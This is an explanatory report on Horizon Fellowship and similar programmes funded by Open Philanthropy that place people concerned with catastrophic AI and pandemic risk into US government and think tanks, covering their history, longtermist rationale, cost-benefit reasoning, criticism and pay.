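# Fellowships and placement programmes that put people concerned with catastrophic risk into government and think tanks

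## What are these placement programmes, and who runs them?

A placement programme selects people with technical or research backgrounds, trains them in how government makes policy, and helps them find posts in government or in think tanks, the research institutes that advise it. The programme usually pays the fellow's salary, while the host office directs the work. The Horizon Institute for Public Service (Horizon), a nonprofit founded in 2022, runs the Horizon Fellowship, the largest such programme in Washington to grow out of concern about global catastrophes. The first funding came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in late 2025. The grantmaker's main funders are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

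The practice of lending outside experts to legislators is older than the programmes concerned with catastrophic risk. When Open Philanthropy announced a fellowship in 2021, it pointed to the science fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) and to TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices. Demand was already high in 2019, when a hundred offices were interested in 30 AAAS congressional fellows. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* announces a sixteenth cohort of 15 fellows for 2026, with subjects ranging from data privacy to energy. The newer programmes cover a much narrower range of subjects.

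### The ideas behind the money

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, dates its rise to the 2010s, when it gained followers at universities, among donors and online, and its members worked mainly on problems such as malaria and the treatment of farm animals. AI safety became a major concern later, especially among longtermist members.

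Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Its adherents think that people who will live centuries from now matter too, and that choices today could decide whether those people exist and how well they live. Strong longtermism is the view that the long-term future should be the main consideration in the most important choices. Many effective altruists accept neither view. Someone can give to malaria charities because the evidence for them is good, without holding any view about the distant future, and someone who works on pandemic prevention may do so because they don't want to die in a pandemic.

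A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a global scale, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of human control over advanced AI. The worst are existential risks, or "x-risks", which threaten human extinction or a collapse with no recovery. Longtermists give these special weight because extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing.

AI and biosecurity dominate the programmes because donors see both as fast-moving technologies that could cause catastrophic harm and that governments have barely begun to regulate. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019), which gives the reasons for a $55 million grant, is the fullest early statement of the case for AI. The foundation expected AI to benefit society overall, but worried about accidents, deliberate misuse and arms races between states. It thought that calls for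 government action would multiply as the technology improved. Nobody could foresee the details of that action, so the grant was meant to help ensure that policymakers had good advice when the time came. The foundation made a similar argument in 2021 for AI and biotechnology together, adding that US policy would shape how both developed. Its website came to divide its work on global catastrophic risks into four areas. Only two named a hazard, advanced AI and pandemics. The others were forecasting and "capacity building", which means spending now on people, skills and institutions that can be useful later.

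### From one think tank to a hundred fellows

The $55 million, paid over five years, went to Georgetown University in Washington to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Georgetown announced the gift on 28 February 2019, according to Muehlhauser's *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (2019). CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had led the US intelligence services' research agency. In Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*, Matheny said the center would focus on AI because demand for policy analysis on the subject had grown much faster than supply. CSET was a think tank and did not itself place people in government, but one of its stated goals was to prepare staff and students for key policy roles. CSET says a later increase of $42 million from Open Philanthropy brought its total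 funding to more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025.

Horizon's founder, Remco Zwetsloot, previously worked at CSET, where he was helping to hire staff in 2019. He is a political scientist and had spent a few months as a contractor at OpenAI. Some candidates knew the technology very well but had no policy experience, so hiring them was a gamble. It was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. Zwetsloot recalled in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that there were very few programmes where the technical candidates could train, and the idea for the fellowship came from that gap.

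Open Philanthropy agreed to try the idea and invited applications for what became the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship, with a deadline of 15 September 2021. Zwetsloot ran the project from inside the foundation because he had no charity of his own, though he says he ran it independently. The following January, Open Philanthropy (2022) recommended $2,869,940 for the first cohort, to cover running costs and grants to fellows and some of their hosts. Horizon, a separate nonprofit, took over the programme in 2022.

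National press criticism followed in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, presented the findings in Fortune as a case of covert influence. The programme kept growing. An undated evaluation, Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, counted more than 50 fellows placed. By early 2026 Horizon put the number above 100 in a recruitment notice, MisuJob's *Program Director*, and said it had supported over 1,000 other people through events, advice and headhunting. These totals are cumulative and self-reported. The number of fellows in government at any one time is smaller, since the total includes alumni and people in think tanks.

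### Where the fellows work

Congress, the executive branch and think tanks all take fellows, but the work differs considerably between them. Congressional fellows join either a member's personal office or a committee's staff. In its 2021 call for applications, Open Philanthropy told applicants for these placements to expect to research technology questions, draft legislation, prepare for hearings and build coalitions, working quickly on a fairly broad set of issues.

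Executive agencies carry out the laws that Congress passes. Fellows there write and edit policy documents, brief senior officials and coordinate with other agencies. The work takes technical expertise and some patience with bureaucracy. Past hosts of Horizon fellows include the Department of Commerce, the Department of State and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA.

Think tanks have no official power. Their fellows do research, organise events, publish reports and brief policymakers. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology policy think tank, have both taken Horizon fellows. A think tank post can also lead to a government placement, because Horizon lets a fellow spend the first year at a think tank and the second in Congress or an agency.

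### What the programmes offer

The Horizon Fellowship pays people a full-time salary to work in these institutions for up to two years. Horizon's call for its 2027 cohort, which appears in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), lists separate tracks for the executive branch, Congress and think tanks. Junior fellows, who typically have less than three years of experience, may go only to think tanks. Horizon began by helping newcomers get a first policy job, and has since added a senior fellow grade for people with at least 12 years' experience, who may lead teams' work and advise senior decision-makers.

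Horizon has also built faster and more specialised fellowships. It launched an AI Rapid Response Fellowship the same month the White House issued an executive order and a national security memorandum on AI, according to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* Opportunity Desk reports that the new fellows work full-time on AI security in executive branch offices and start as soon as possible. Horizon runs another fellowship for the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's programme to use AI in science.

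Other organisations pay people to do research close to government without placing them in official posts. GovAI, a research institute that began at Oxford University as the Centre for the Governance of AI, runs seasonal fellowships in Washington. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes fellows from a range of professions who each carried out a research project between June and August under an expert supervisor. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, offers a similar fellowship, with three months of full-time work on a mentored policy project, in Washington or remotely, according to Opportunities for Youth's *Fully Funded AI Policy Fellowship 2025* (2026).

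Such research posts can reach people in government without placing anyone there. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists 28 people, ten of them senior fellows. The list includes a second-year undergraduate, a former principal deputy assistant secretary of the US Army, a Marine Corps pilot, and an official who works on national security at the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced AI. The Federation of American Scientists, a much older policy organisation, has fellows working on similar questions, including how officials should evaluate advanced AI models before government uses them (*Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier*, 2026).

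The lightest form of support is training and advice. Horizon's Career Accelerator is a part-time, remote, nine-month programme that gives participants a mentor, optional classes, help with applications and introductions to hiring managers. Horizon also offers grants of up to $100,000 per participant, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)*. One permitted use is to support people in unpaid or underpaid policy roles, so a grant can work much like a fellowship salary. Grants have been fairly rare so far. A Horizon job notice, Mediabistro's *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*, mentions 45 participants in the second cohort and 15 approved grants, with plans to serve 100 to 150 people a year.

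Shorter events can lead into the longer programmes. Horizon and the Foundation for American Innovation jointly run a workshop on AI and security, and Harvard University's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026) notes that many past participants went on to the Horizon Fellowship, the Accelerator or the foundation's own Conservative AI Policy Fellowship. The biosecurity equivalent is the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative, a part-time fellowship with three workshops a year. It began well before CSET and Horizon. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Center for Health Security announces fellows accepted to Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that the fellowship had 25 places for more than 270 applicants in its thirteenth year.

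### What "longtermist-aligned" can mean

People who call these programmes longtermist, or aligned with effective altruism, may be referring to the donor's motive, how a programme selects its fellows, or what the fellows believe. Evidence about one of these is only weak evidence about the others.

The donor's motive is the easiest to document. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2021 that managing the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology on society was among its top priorities, and that it wanted to help people interested in its priority areas try out policy work. This explains the launch but not every later gift, since Horizon has other donors, who may have other reasons.

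It is less clear whether selectors favour people who worry about catastrophe. The 2021 fellowship was for people with an interest in, experience with *or* expertise relevant to the long-term effects of these technologies, so an applicant could in principle qualify on expertise alone. Applicants also had to write a short statement of motivation. Horizon's call for 2027 has dropped the reference to the long term and asks for people who want to work on the hardest problems in emerging technology policy. Horizon calls itself nonpartisan, and in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, it denies screening applicants for ideology and says that it takes no policy positions. The same article counts nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Those numbers support Horizon's claim to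 be nonpartisan, but they aren't evidence about whether it favours people who worry about catastrophe, because there are such people in both parties.

An applicant pool can also lean one way without any screening. *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a listing on an effective altruism website, categorises the programme under "Global catastrophic risks". The label is the website's, not Horizon's, but members of the movement who look for careers there will find the fellowship, and some will apply.

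Fellows' beliefs seem to vary. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows hold a wide range of views on effective altruism and that some are sceptical of it. A few have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. In an undated forum post, *Horizon Institute for Public Service is not x-risk-pilled*, a writer who wants more attention paid to existential risk warned that people at Horizon mostly do not share that priority. Some readers reported different experiences with a minority of Horizon people, and one who agreed with the warning said they had only weak evidence. This evidence is anecdotal, and nobody appears to have surveyed the fellows. Still, it would be odd for people inside the movement to complain about this if Horizon's fellows reliably shared their views.

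A fellow's daily work doesn't have to reflect the donor's reasons for funding the programme. One early fellow helped run the federal programme that gave out free COVID tests and masks, and others studied how to audit AI tools for equity or looked at technology infrastructure in Africa.

Critics and defenders of these programmes often address different questions. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Washington Examiner that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest. That objection is about the donor, and would apply even if none of the fellows believed in longtermism. Horizon replies that it does not screen for ideology and that its fellows disagree with one another, which answers a different criticism, that it deliberately places longtermists in public offices.

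## Why would someone concerned with the far future pay for government staff?

Donors who fund placements to protect the long-term future believe that the welfare of future generations matters a great deal. They also have a practical argument for capacity-building. Governments will make decisions that raise or lower catastrophic risk, and few officials have the expertise to make them well. Chances to change policy come suddenly, and the people best able to use them are already in post. Careers also last for decades, so helping someone into a first job now may affect decisions twenty years later. Someone could accept this practical argument without sharing the donors' moral view, and still think better-informed officials are worth funding.

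### How much the far future counts

The most careful defence of the moral claim is *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, by the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021). They argue that in the most important decisions people face today, including how to give away money and which career to choose, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, meaning everything from about a century from now. Much of the argument depends on how many people may live then. Their most cautious figure is 100 trillion, which assumes humanity stays on Earth and lasts about a million years. Their main estimate is a trillion trillion, which gives some weight to space settlement and conscious digital beings.

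The size of the future matters to a donor only if some effects of present actions last. Greaves and MacAskill accept that most effects may fade, but they think some do not, because the world can enter a state that it then stays in for a very long time. Examples are extinction and permanent rule by a superintelligent AI, or by a dictator who uses one. Changing the chance of entering such a state has effects that last as long as the state does. They name two ways to reduce the risk from advanced AI: technical safety research, and policy work to get countries and companies to cooperate.

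They also think that a donor who can't yet tell what would help can still do something useful, such as paying for research or saving the money until a better opportunity appears. The case for training future officials is similar, because a donor who doesn't know which AI laws to support can pay now to train people who may be able to judge later.

The argument depends on assumptions that many people reject. One is that a person's welfare counts equally whenever that person lives, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest yearly discount would defeat the argument. Another is that a tiny probability of an enormous benefit can outweigh a near-certain smaller one.

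### Why government, and why staff

Open Philanthropy's favourite example of what government can do about a catastrophic risk comes from the end of the Cold War. According to Muehlhauser's *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, a 2020 account of Open Philanthropy's grants, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on Soviet nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union was breaking up in 1991. Carnegie's president arranged a meeting where Ash Carter and colleagues presented the task force's report to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Carter then helped draft the Nunn-Lugar Act, which paid former Soviet states to dismantle their weapons, including more than 7,600 warheads by 2013. Muehlhauser used the story only to show that technology policy can greatly reduce a catastrophic risk, but it also shows why staff matter, because three of the senators' aides were already working on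 a similar plan when Carter briefed them.

Congressional aides do most of the work of writing laws. Senator Ted Kennedy, cited in 80,000 Hours' *Congressional staffing*, said they did 95% of the drafting and negotiating. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit with roots in effective altruism that advises people on how to do good with their careers. Its review also describes how aides can bring new problems to a legislator's attention. In the early 1980s, Tim Westmoreland, an aide to Representative Henry Waxman, visited the Centers for Disease Control and met a scientist who had noticed that gay men in Los Angeles were falling ill with a deadly pneumonia. Westmoreland later organised Congress's first hearing on AIDS, in 1982.

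There is good evidence that Congress is short of staff. The R Street Institute (2018), a free-market think tank outside the longtermist movement, found that staff numbers had fallen significantly since 1979. As an immediate remedy, it proposed recruiting young lawyers who could draft and analyse bills on any subject. This general shortage doesn't show that Congress most needs people who understand AI or pandemics. The evidence for a technical shortage comes mostly from organisations that want to fill it. Founders Pledge, which recommends Horizon to donors, reports that less than 1% of people with new AI doctorates enter government, where hiring is slow and pay is far below the private sector's. In *Working in US AI policy* (2019), 80,000 Hours reports that senior officials told its staff they struggled to find AI talent, but much of that demand was probably for engineers.

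A policy window is a short period in which a change that was politically impossible becomes possible, often because of a crisis or a sudden rise in public attention. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 may have opened one for AI. 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination* connects the release with growing interest in regulation and more prominent discussion of catastrophic risk. Legislators who act in a window have to use whatever ideas and advisers are available, and the resulting laws can be poor. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* gives the example of opioids. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018, with broad public support, but they dealt mainly with prescriptions, while illegal fentanyl was driving the increase in deaths, which continued through 2022.

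The window argument favours people who already work in government. Someone who starts looking for a job after the crisis begins will probably arrive too late, and will lack the contacts and trust that make colleagues listen. The White House can act especially fast in a crisis, according to *The US AI policy landscape*, a summary of a 2025 guide by 80,000 Hours, but its jobs are among the hardest to get. People usually reach them through earlier posts, so preparation has to start years ahead.

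80,000 Hours wanted at least 20 senior officials with a background in advanced AI, because it expected at least that many senior offices to deal with the subject. It estimated that about 200 people would have to enter government to produce them, assuming that a typical entrant has a 10% chance of eventually reaching a senior role. The 10% is largely a guess. In a simple model of promotion in Washington, the average federal employee spent 6% of a career in the top grade of the civil service, and 80,000 Hours assumed that its readers would do better than average.

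Faster AI progress also weakens the argument most at the step that relies on a long career. 80,000 Hours narrowed its work in 2025 to helping the transition to artificial general intelligence (AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work) go well. If that transition comes within a few years, a 25-year-old who would reach a senior post at 45 will get there too late to influence it. Donors who expect this have more reason to fund experienced people who can be useful at once, and Horizon's newer senior and rapid-response fellowships suit that aim better than its junior ones.

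### The conservative legal movement as a model

In 2017 Open Philanthropy published Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, a study of how young fields had grown, written with the risks of advanced AI in mind. Muehlhauser found that the obvious methods, such as fellowships, conferences and research centres, had often worked. One of his main cases was the American conservative legal movement, as the political scientist Steven Teles described it in a 2008 book.

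Teles began with the liberals whom the movement opposed. The New Deal of the 1930s created many government jobs for liberal lawyers, who later moved into law firms, universities and civil rights groups. By the 1960s they and their successors dominated the profession. Conservatives first responded by funding regional law firms that depended on local businessmen, who dropped their free-market principles whenever state intervention helped their companies. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a scathing report for a conservative foundation, in which he urged donors to stop paying for easily measured activities such as court briefs, to compete with liberals in the universities, and to prepare for a long intellectual contest.

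Many donors took the advice and supported the Federalist Society. Conservative law students founded it in the early 1980s to hold debates, and it became a network for recruiting and training lawyers. Donors also supported Henry Manne, an academic who had been running economics seminars for judges. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one. Former students spread the ideas further when they became clerks, the young lawyers who help judges write decisions. Teles told Holland (2014), in *Long Before McCutcheon, Conservatives Invested in Pushing Our Legal Culture Rightward*, that changing people's ideas takes decades, whereas liberal donors wanted results in two or three years.

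The conservative legal movement also had candidates ready when a Supreme Court seat opened. In 2005 President George W. Bush nominated Harriet Miers, mainly for her loyalty, according to City Journal's *Unfinished Legal Business*. Conservative lawyers had spent 30 years preparing better-qualified candidates, and they protested until Miers withdrew and Bush chose Samuel Alito, a judge they approved of. Somin (2009), in *Lessons from the Rise of Legal Conservatism*, concludes from Teles's book that legal change requires trained people to carry it out as well as demand from voters and interest groups.

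The story of the conservative legal movement is attractive to donors partly because the sums were modest. Conservative foundations gave at least $4.45 million to the economic study of law between 1985 and 1989. Levine points out in *Steve Teles' The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* that liberal legal work had far more funding than the conservatives did. Teles told Hartmann in an interview for Philanthropy Daily that donors often matter most when a movement is just getting started.

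Bioethics may be an even closer parallel, because outsiders also supplied expertise about a new technology. Doctors had neglected the ethical questions that heart transplants and research scandals raised in the 1960s. A small group of philosophers and theologians began working on them, with perhaps $10 million to $20 million from foundations and other funders, and became the recognised experts just when courts and government commissions needed them. Their influence on early laws lasted for decades.

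These precedents don't transfer easily to fellowships in AI policy. Federal judges serve for life and decide cases themselves, while a fellow has a temporary post and advises someone else. The Federalist Society was openly conservative and gave its members decades to argue about what conservatives should want. Horizon is nonpartisan and takes no policy positions, so its alumni have no shared programme to carry into office. Teles also thought the movement's networks were so useful partly because nobody had set out to build them. Judges went to Manne's seminars for intellectual stimulation, and the contacts were a by-product. A placement programme tries to produce contacts and careers directly. Teles warned against copying the movement's organisations.

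Money may also explain more of the success than the strategy does. Muehlhauser thought this especially likely for the free-market economists who became dominant around 1980. They had spent decades developing their ideas and were ready when the economic crises of the 1970s discredited their rivals. But their policies also benefited large companies and rich people, who paid to spread them. Preventing a catastrophe benefits nearly everyone a little, so few people have a strong reason to pay for it. Muehlhauser's evidence was also limited. He wanted to spend less than ten hours on the legal movement, and largely relied on Teles. He chose his cases mostly for their similarity to the young field of AI risk and for the sources available. They include two fields that hardly grew, but movements that used the conservatives' methods and failed may be missing because no one wrote a good history of them.

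### What chance of success would justify the cost?

A two-year placement costs roughly $265,000 in stipend, health support and allowances, not counting selection and training. Whether that money is well spent depends on how likely the fellow is to improve an important decision and how much the improvement is worth.

A placement may bring ordinary public benefits, such as better government spending. Government employees told 80,000 Hours about several cases in which a single aide on an appropriations committee had raised or cut an agency's budget by about $100 million. One senior official thought that adding this much to an excellent programme was as good as moving $50 million to similar work outside government. If the whole $50 million is generously counted as a gain to the public, the placement breaks even when the fellow has a 0.53% chance, or about one in 190, of bringing about one such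 decision. That seems achievable, though few fellows work on an appropriations committee.

Breaking even is a low standard for a foundation that could spend the money elsewhere. Open Philanthropy traditionally looked for about 100 times as much benefit as cost. To meet that standard, the placement would have to produce $26.5 million in expected benefit, which requires a 53% chance of the same $50 million decision. Malaria nets save a life for about $4,000, according to the figure Greaves and MacAskill use, so $265,000 spent on nets would save about 66 people. To do as well, a fellow working on a decision that could save 1,000 lives would need a 6.6% chance of success.

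The longtermist calculation gives a very different result. Suppose that a better decision would lower the chance of an existential catastrophe by one in a million, a figure chosen only for illustration. With 100 trillion future lives at stake, Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate, the decision is worth 100 million lives in expectation. The fellow then needs only about a one in 1.5 million chance of success to match the malaria nets. On their main estimate, the required chance is ten billion times smaller. Almost any placement would pass this test, so the test can't help a donor tell good placements from bad ones.

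The comparison therefore depends on the assumed probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and think that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. At that rate, $265,000 would save 265,000 future lives on the cautious estimate. They admit that no hard quantitative evidence exists for this. If the chance of catastrophe and the share that $1 billion prevents were both only 0.001%, they calculate that the same $265,000 would save fewer than three lives, far fewer than the nets would. They call that combination unreasonable but accept that the issue is contentious.

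Both calculations also assume that the influence is good. The table drops that assumption and gives the fellow a 1% chance of changing one decision, with a bad change doing as much harm as a good one does good. The second column uses the $50 million decision, and the third uses the one-in-a-million change in existential risk with 100 trillion future lives.

| Chance that the change is for the better | Expected public benefit | Expected future lives saved |
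|---|---|---|
| 100% | $500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 60% | $100,000 | 200,000 |
| 50% | $0 | 0 |
| 45% | −$50,000 | −100,000 |

On the ordinary calculation, the fellow's judgement has to be right about 77% of the time to recover the $265,000. On the longtermist calculation, a placement does more good than the malaria nets if the fellow is right perceptibly more than 50% of the time, but it is a disaster if that rate falls below 50%. A longtermist donor should therefore worry less about the price of a placement than about whether the fellow will push in the right direction.

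A donor can act on longtermist reasoning privately, but a government can't easily do so. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, point out that this reasoning would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which rules it out as a guide for democratic governments. They think standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes. If they are right, a fellow can make the case for pandemic preparedness to any host office without mentioning the far future.

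### Replaceability

A fellow's contribution is the difference between what happens with the fellow in the post and what would have happened otherwise. If the fellow has a 1% chance of improving the $50 million decision, and the person who would have had the job has a 0.8% chance, the placement adds only 0.2 percentage points, which is worth $100,000 and is less than the placement costs. The same problem applies to the Nunn-Lugar example, since the senators' own aides might have produced a similar law without the foundations' report.

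Defenders can reply that without the fellow, the office would often have had nobody. Open Philanthropy noted in 2021 that TechCongress had received seven placement offers for each fellow it selected the year before, so most of the interested offices must have gone without one. But the offices didn't have to pay the fellows' salaries, so their interest is weak evidence of how much difference a fellow would make. Some fellows might also have reached government through another fellowship, in which case the donor mostly saved someone else the cost.

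The other reply is that the fellow has what 80,000 Hours calls an "edge" over a typical member of staff, such as specialist knowledge or more attention to the long-term effects of policy. A programme can select for specialist knowledge without asking what applicants believe, but the benefit may have little to do with catastrophic risk. If the edge is concern about the long-term future, the programme would have to favour applicants who have it, which Horizon denies doing. 80,000 Hours itself doesn't know how far such concern leads to better decisions than a typical talented official would make.

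### The risk of doing harm

Muehlhauser acknowledged in 2020 that Open Philanthropy often couldn't tell whether a policy would help. Tighter regulation in the US and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI development might bring growth that makes politics more cooperative, or might leave less time to prepare. He called this "sign uncertainty" because it was unclear whether the effect would be positive or negative, as well as how large it would be. This uncertainty often stopped the foundation from pursuing a goal.

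80,000 Hours rates government work as more likely to do inadvertent harm than most other careers in AI governance, since a law is much harder to reverse than a mistaken think tank report. A fellow might help suppress a very beneficial technology, or reassure people that someone is managing a risk when nobody is. If AI safety became associated with one political camp, the other could also more easily dismiss it altogether. Bioethics is a warning, because its funders clearly changed medicine but people still disagree about whether the change was for the better.

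Greaves and MacAskill consider a hard version of this worry. Someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the far future would probably not have thought of speeding up the scientific revolution, and might have backed spreading Christianity by force. People today may be missing something just as important. Greaves and MacAskill reply that decision-makers can only act on what they know, and that it is too pessimistic to think an effort to make AI safer is as likely to backfire as to succeed. That reply is plausible for safety research, but less convincing for a fellow choosing between two export rules when specialists disagree about which one reduces the risk.

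Paying for people rather than a particular law partly addresses this uncertainty, because people can change their minds as the evidence improves. Host offices also direct their work and can reject bad advice. Officials told 80,000 Hours that they had more often done good by stopping harmful policies than by starting valuable ones, and stopping a harmful policy may require less certainty about the ideal one. But when there is a chance to change policy, someone still has to recommend something, and the donor's money will have done good only if the recommendation is right.

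### Public advocacy as an alternative

Donors could spend the same money on changing public opinion, and the environmental movement is the best historical argument for doing so. Between 1965 and 1970, the share of Americans who named air and water pollution as a national problem needing more government attention rose from 17% to 53%. Congress passed most of the main environmental laws in the 1960s and 1970s. Muehlhauser found that foundations gave many environmental groups their first funding, but that the movement grew mainly through ordinary members and small donors. The policies it sought often obstructed big business, so it lacked the rich natural allies that the free-market economists had.

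His study also describes cases where publicity seems to have backfired. Advocates of cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, sought popular attention before they had done much scientific work. So did advocates of molecular nanotechnology, which would build objects atom by atom. Both groups were dismissive of established scientists, who responded by keeping them out of the mainstream. Muehlhauser acknowledged that the ideas may have been too weak to succeed anyway, but early donors in AI safety had reason to worry about their cause looking fringe.

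Public pressure is also poorly suited to getting the details of a law right. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 was the work of Senator Henry Jackson, and the major environmental organisations had almost no part in it. Its vague requirement for environmental impact statements was nearly cut from the final version. Campaigners later realised they could sue agencies over missing or inadequate statements, and such lawsuits became one of their most important tools. The law depended on public concern about pollution, but also on a senator with clear aims and some luck in the courts.

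That history suggests advocacy and staffing work better together than apart, and the balance between them should depend on which is scarcer. When Open Philanthropy started its fellowship in 2021, few voters were thinking about advanced AI, so it was reasonable to train a small group of staff first. 80,000 Hours now cites a poll in which 65% of Americans said the government has done too little to regulate AI, and concludes that the harder problem is turning this demand into rules that work, which favours staffing. But a general wish for more regulation doesn't show that voters will punish legislators for inaction, and a well-informed aide can do little for a member who sees no reason to act.

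## How does a fellow get into a public office, and who pays?

Someone who applied for the 2027 Horizon Fellowship by the 30 August 2026 deadline can expect to start work in Washington the following summer. Fellows have to find their own host offices. Horizon's start-up money came almost entirely from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Much of its later income came through charitable funds that don't have to name the original donor.

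### From application to desk

Horizon's application form asks mainly for administrative details and short answers of up to 100 words, according to *Horizon Fellowship 2027 for Emerging Tech Experts (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026). In 2021, Open Philanthropy asked for a personal statement of up to 700 words, an essay of up to 500 words and, for think tank posts, a writing sample. Horizon follows the form with interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. Its target for making most offers was the end of November 2026, according to the call that Binghamton University published.

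Applicants don't need policy experience. Competitive applicants can usually show that they know their technology from a job, a degree, research or serious private study. They must have the right to work in the United States. In 2021 Open Philanthropy warned permanent residents that they might not qualify for posts that require a security clearance, which are mostly in the executive branch. People disagree about whether selectors also favour certain beliefs about AI risk.

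Training runs from January to March. Rutgers University describes it as ten weeks of remote, part-time work, so candidates can keep a job or finish a degree. They learn how the federal government operates and practise writing memos and analysing policy, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work on technology policy. The training is fairly light. In the 2022 pilot, most candidates trained for about seven hours a week over eight weeks, a total of about 56 hours plus the weekend. Those bound for Congress instead trained full-time in Washington for three weeks, but Horizon now puts all tracks through the same process.

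The fellows look for hosts in April and May. They decide which offices to approach, while Horizon makes introductions, comments on their applications and prepares them for interviews. Most fellows receive several offers, and Horizon reports that nearly 100% find a host. The pilot gave most candidates two months to find a host, and anyone who didn't had to leave the programme.

Zwetsloot also told Politico, for *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), that Horizon does not direct fellows to particular congressional offices. It can still affect where they go, because it decides who enters the pool and whom they meet. In the pilot, staff discussed possible hosts with each candidate and then introduced the candidate to the hiring managers on the resulting shortlist. An outsider can't easily tell how often a fellow ends up in an office because someone at Horizon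 suggested it.

Horizon starts paying the salary when the placement begins, usually in the summer, and the host supervises the work from then on. A spokesperson for Senator Martin Heinrich, for example, told Politico that the senator's Horizon fellow always worked under senior aides and legislative staff. Horizon keeps in touch to offer professional support and help finding a permanent job. Zwetsloot says Horizon leaves the fellow's agenda to the fellow and the host.

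The host's control over a fellow is a weaker safeguard where the fellowship's funder also funds the host. Of the 15 fellows in Horizon's first cohort, ten went to think tanks and other nonprofits, three to executive agencies and two to the Senate. Good Ventures Foundation's tax return for the year to June 2023 lists $26.7 million in general support for RAND, a large policy research organisation, and $17.9 million for CSET. Both organisations hosted Horizon fellows that year. Good Ventures could therefore have helped to pay both a fellow and the fellow's supervisor there, which would not happen in a senator's office. CSET and RAND both told Politico that funders have no control over their findings.

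### Levels, tracks and pay

Horizon pays fellows according to their experience, on terms that rose noticeably for 2027.

| Level | Typical experience | Tracks open | First term | Base salary, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years, no PhD | Think tank only | 6 months | $78,000 |
| Fellow | 3 years or more, or a PhD | All three | 12 months | $130,000 |
| Senior fellow | 12 years or more, with leadership experience | All three | 12 months | $190,000 or more |

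Every fellow also receives $17,000 in place of employee benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. Fellows may be able to renew for a second term, so the usual maximum is one year for junior fellows and two years for the others.

*2026 Horizon Fellowship* lists salaries of $113,000 for fellows and $75,000 for juniors in the 2026 cohort, plus $15,000 for health costs. The standard salary has risen by 15% in a year, and the junior salary by 4%. If Horizon pays the benefits money annually, a fellow who stays for two years will now cost it about $300,000 in pay and allowances, compared with roughly $265,000 on the 2026 terms.

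In 2023, when most fellows earned $105,000, Zwetsloot explained why the programme did not try to match technology industry pay. He wanted people who would later accept a government salary, and thought paying too much would attract people who wouldn't. That balance is harder to strike with the new senior grade, because someone with 12 years' experience may need $190,000 to consider leaving a company, but a higher salary also means a larger possible pay cut when the fellowship ends. Horizon reports that over 90% of alumni have moved into full-time policy and government roles, though that figure predates the senior grade.

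### How the programme left Open Philanthropy

Politico described Horizon as a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy "effectively created" in 2022. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for the funder, said that Horizon's founders started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy and remained consultants until they could set up their own legal entity and pay fellows directly. He added that even while they were consultants, the foundation "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement".

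Open Philanthropy paid for the first fellowship, gave it its name and advertised it as its own. The first grant, of nearly $3 million, also appears in Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*. It comes to about $191,000 for each of the 15 fellows Open Philanthropy listed, including the cost of running the programme.

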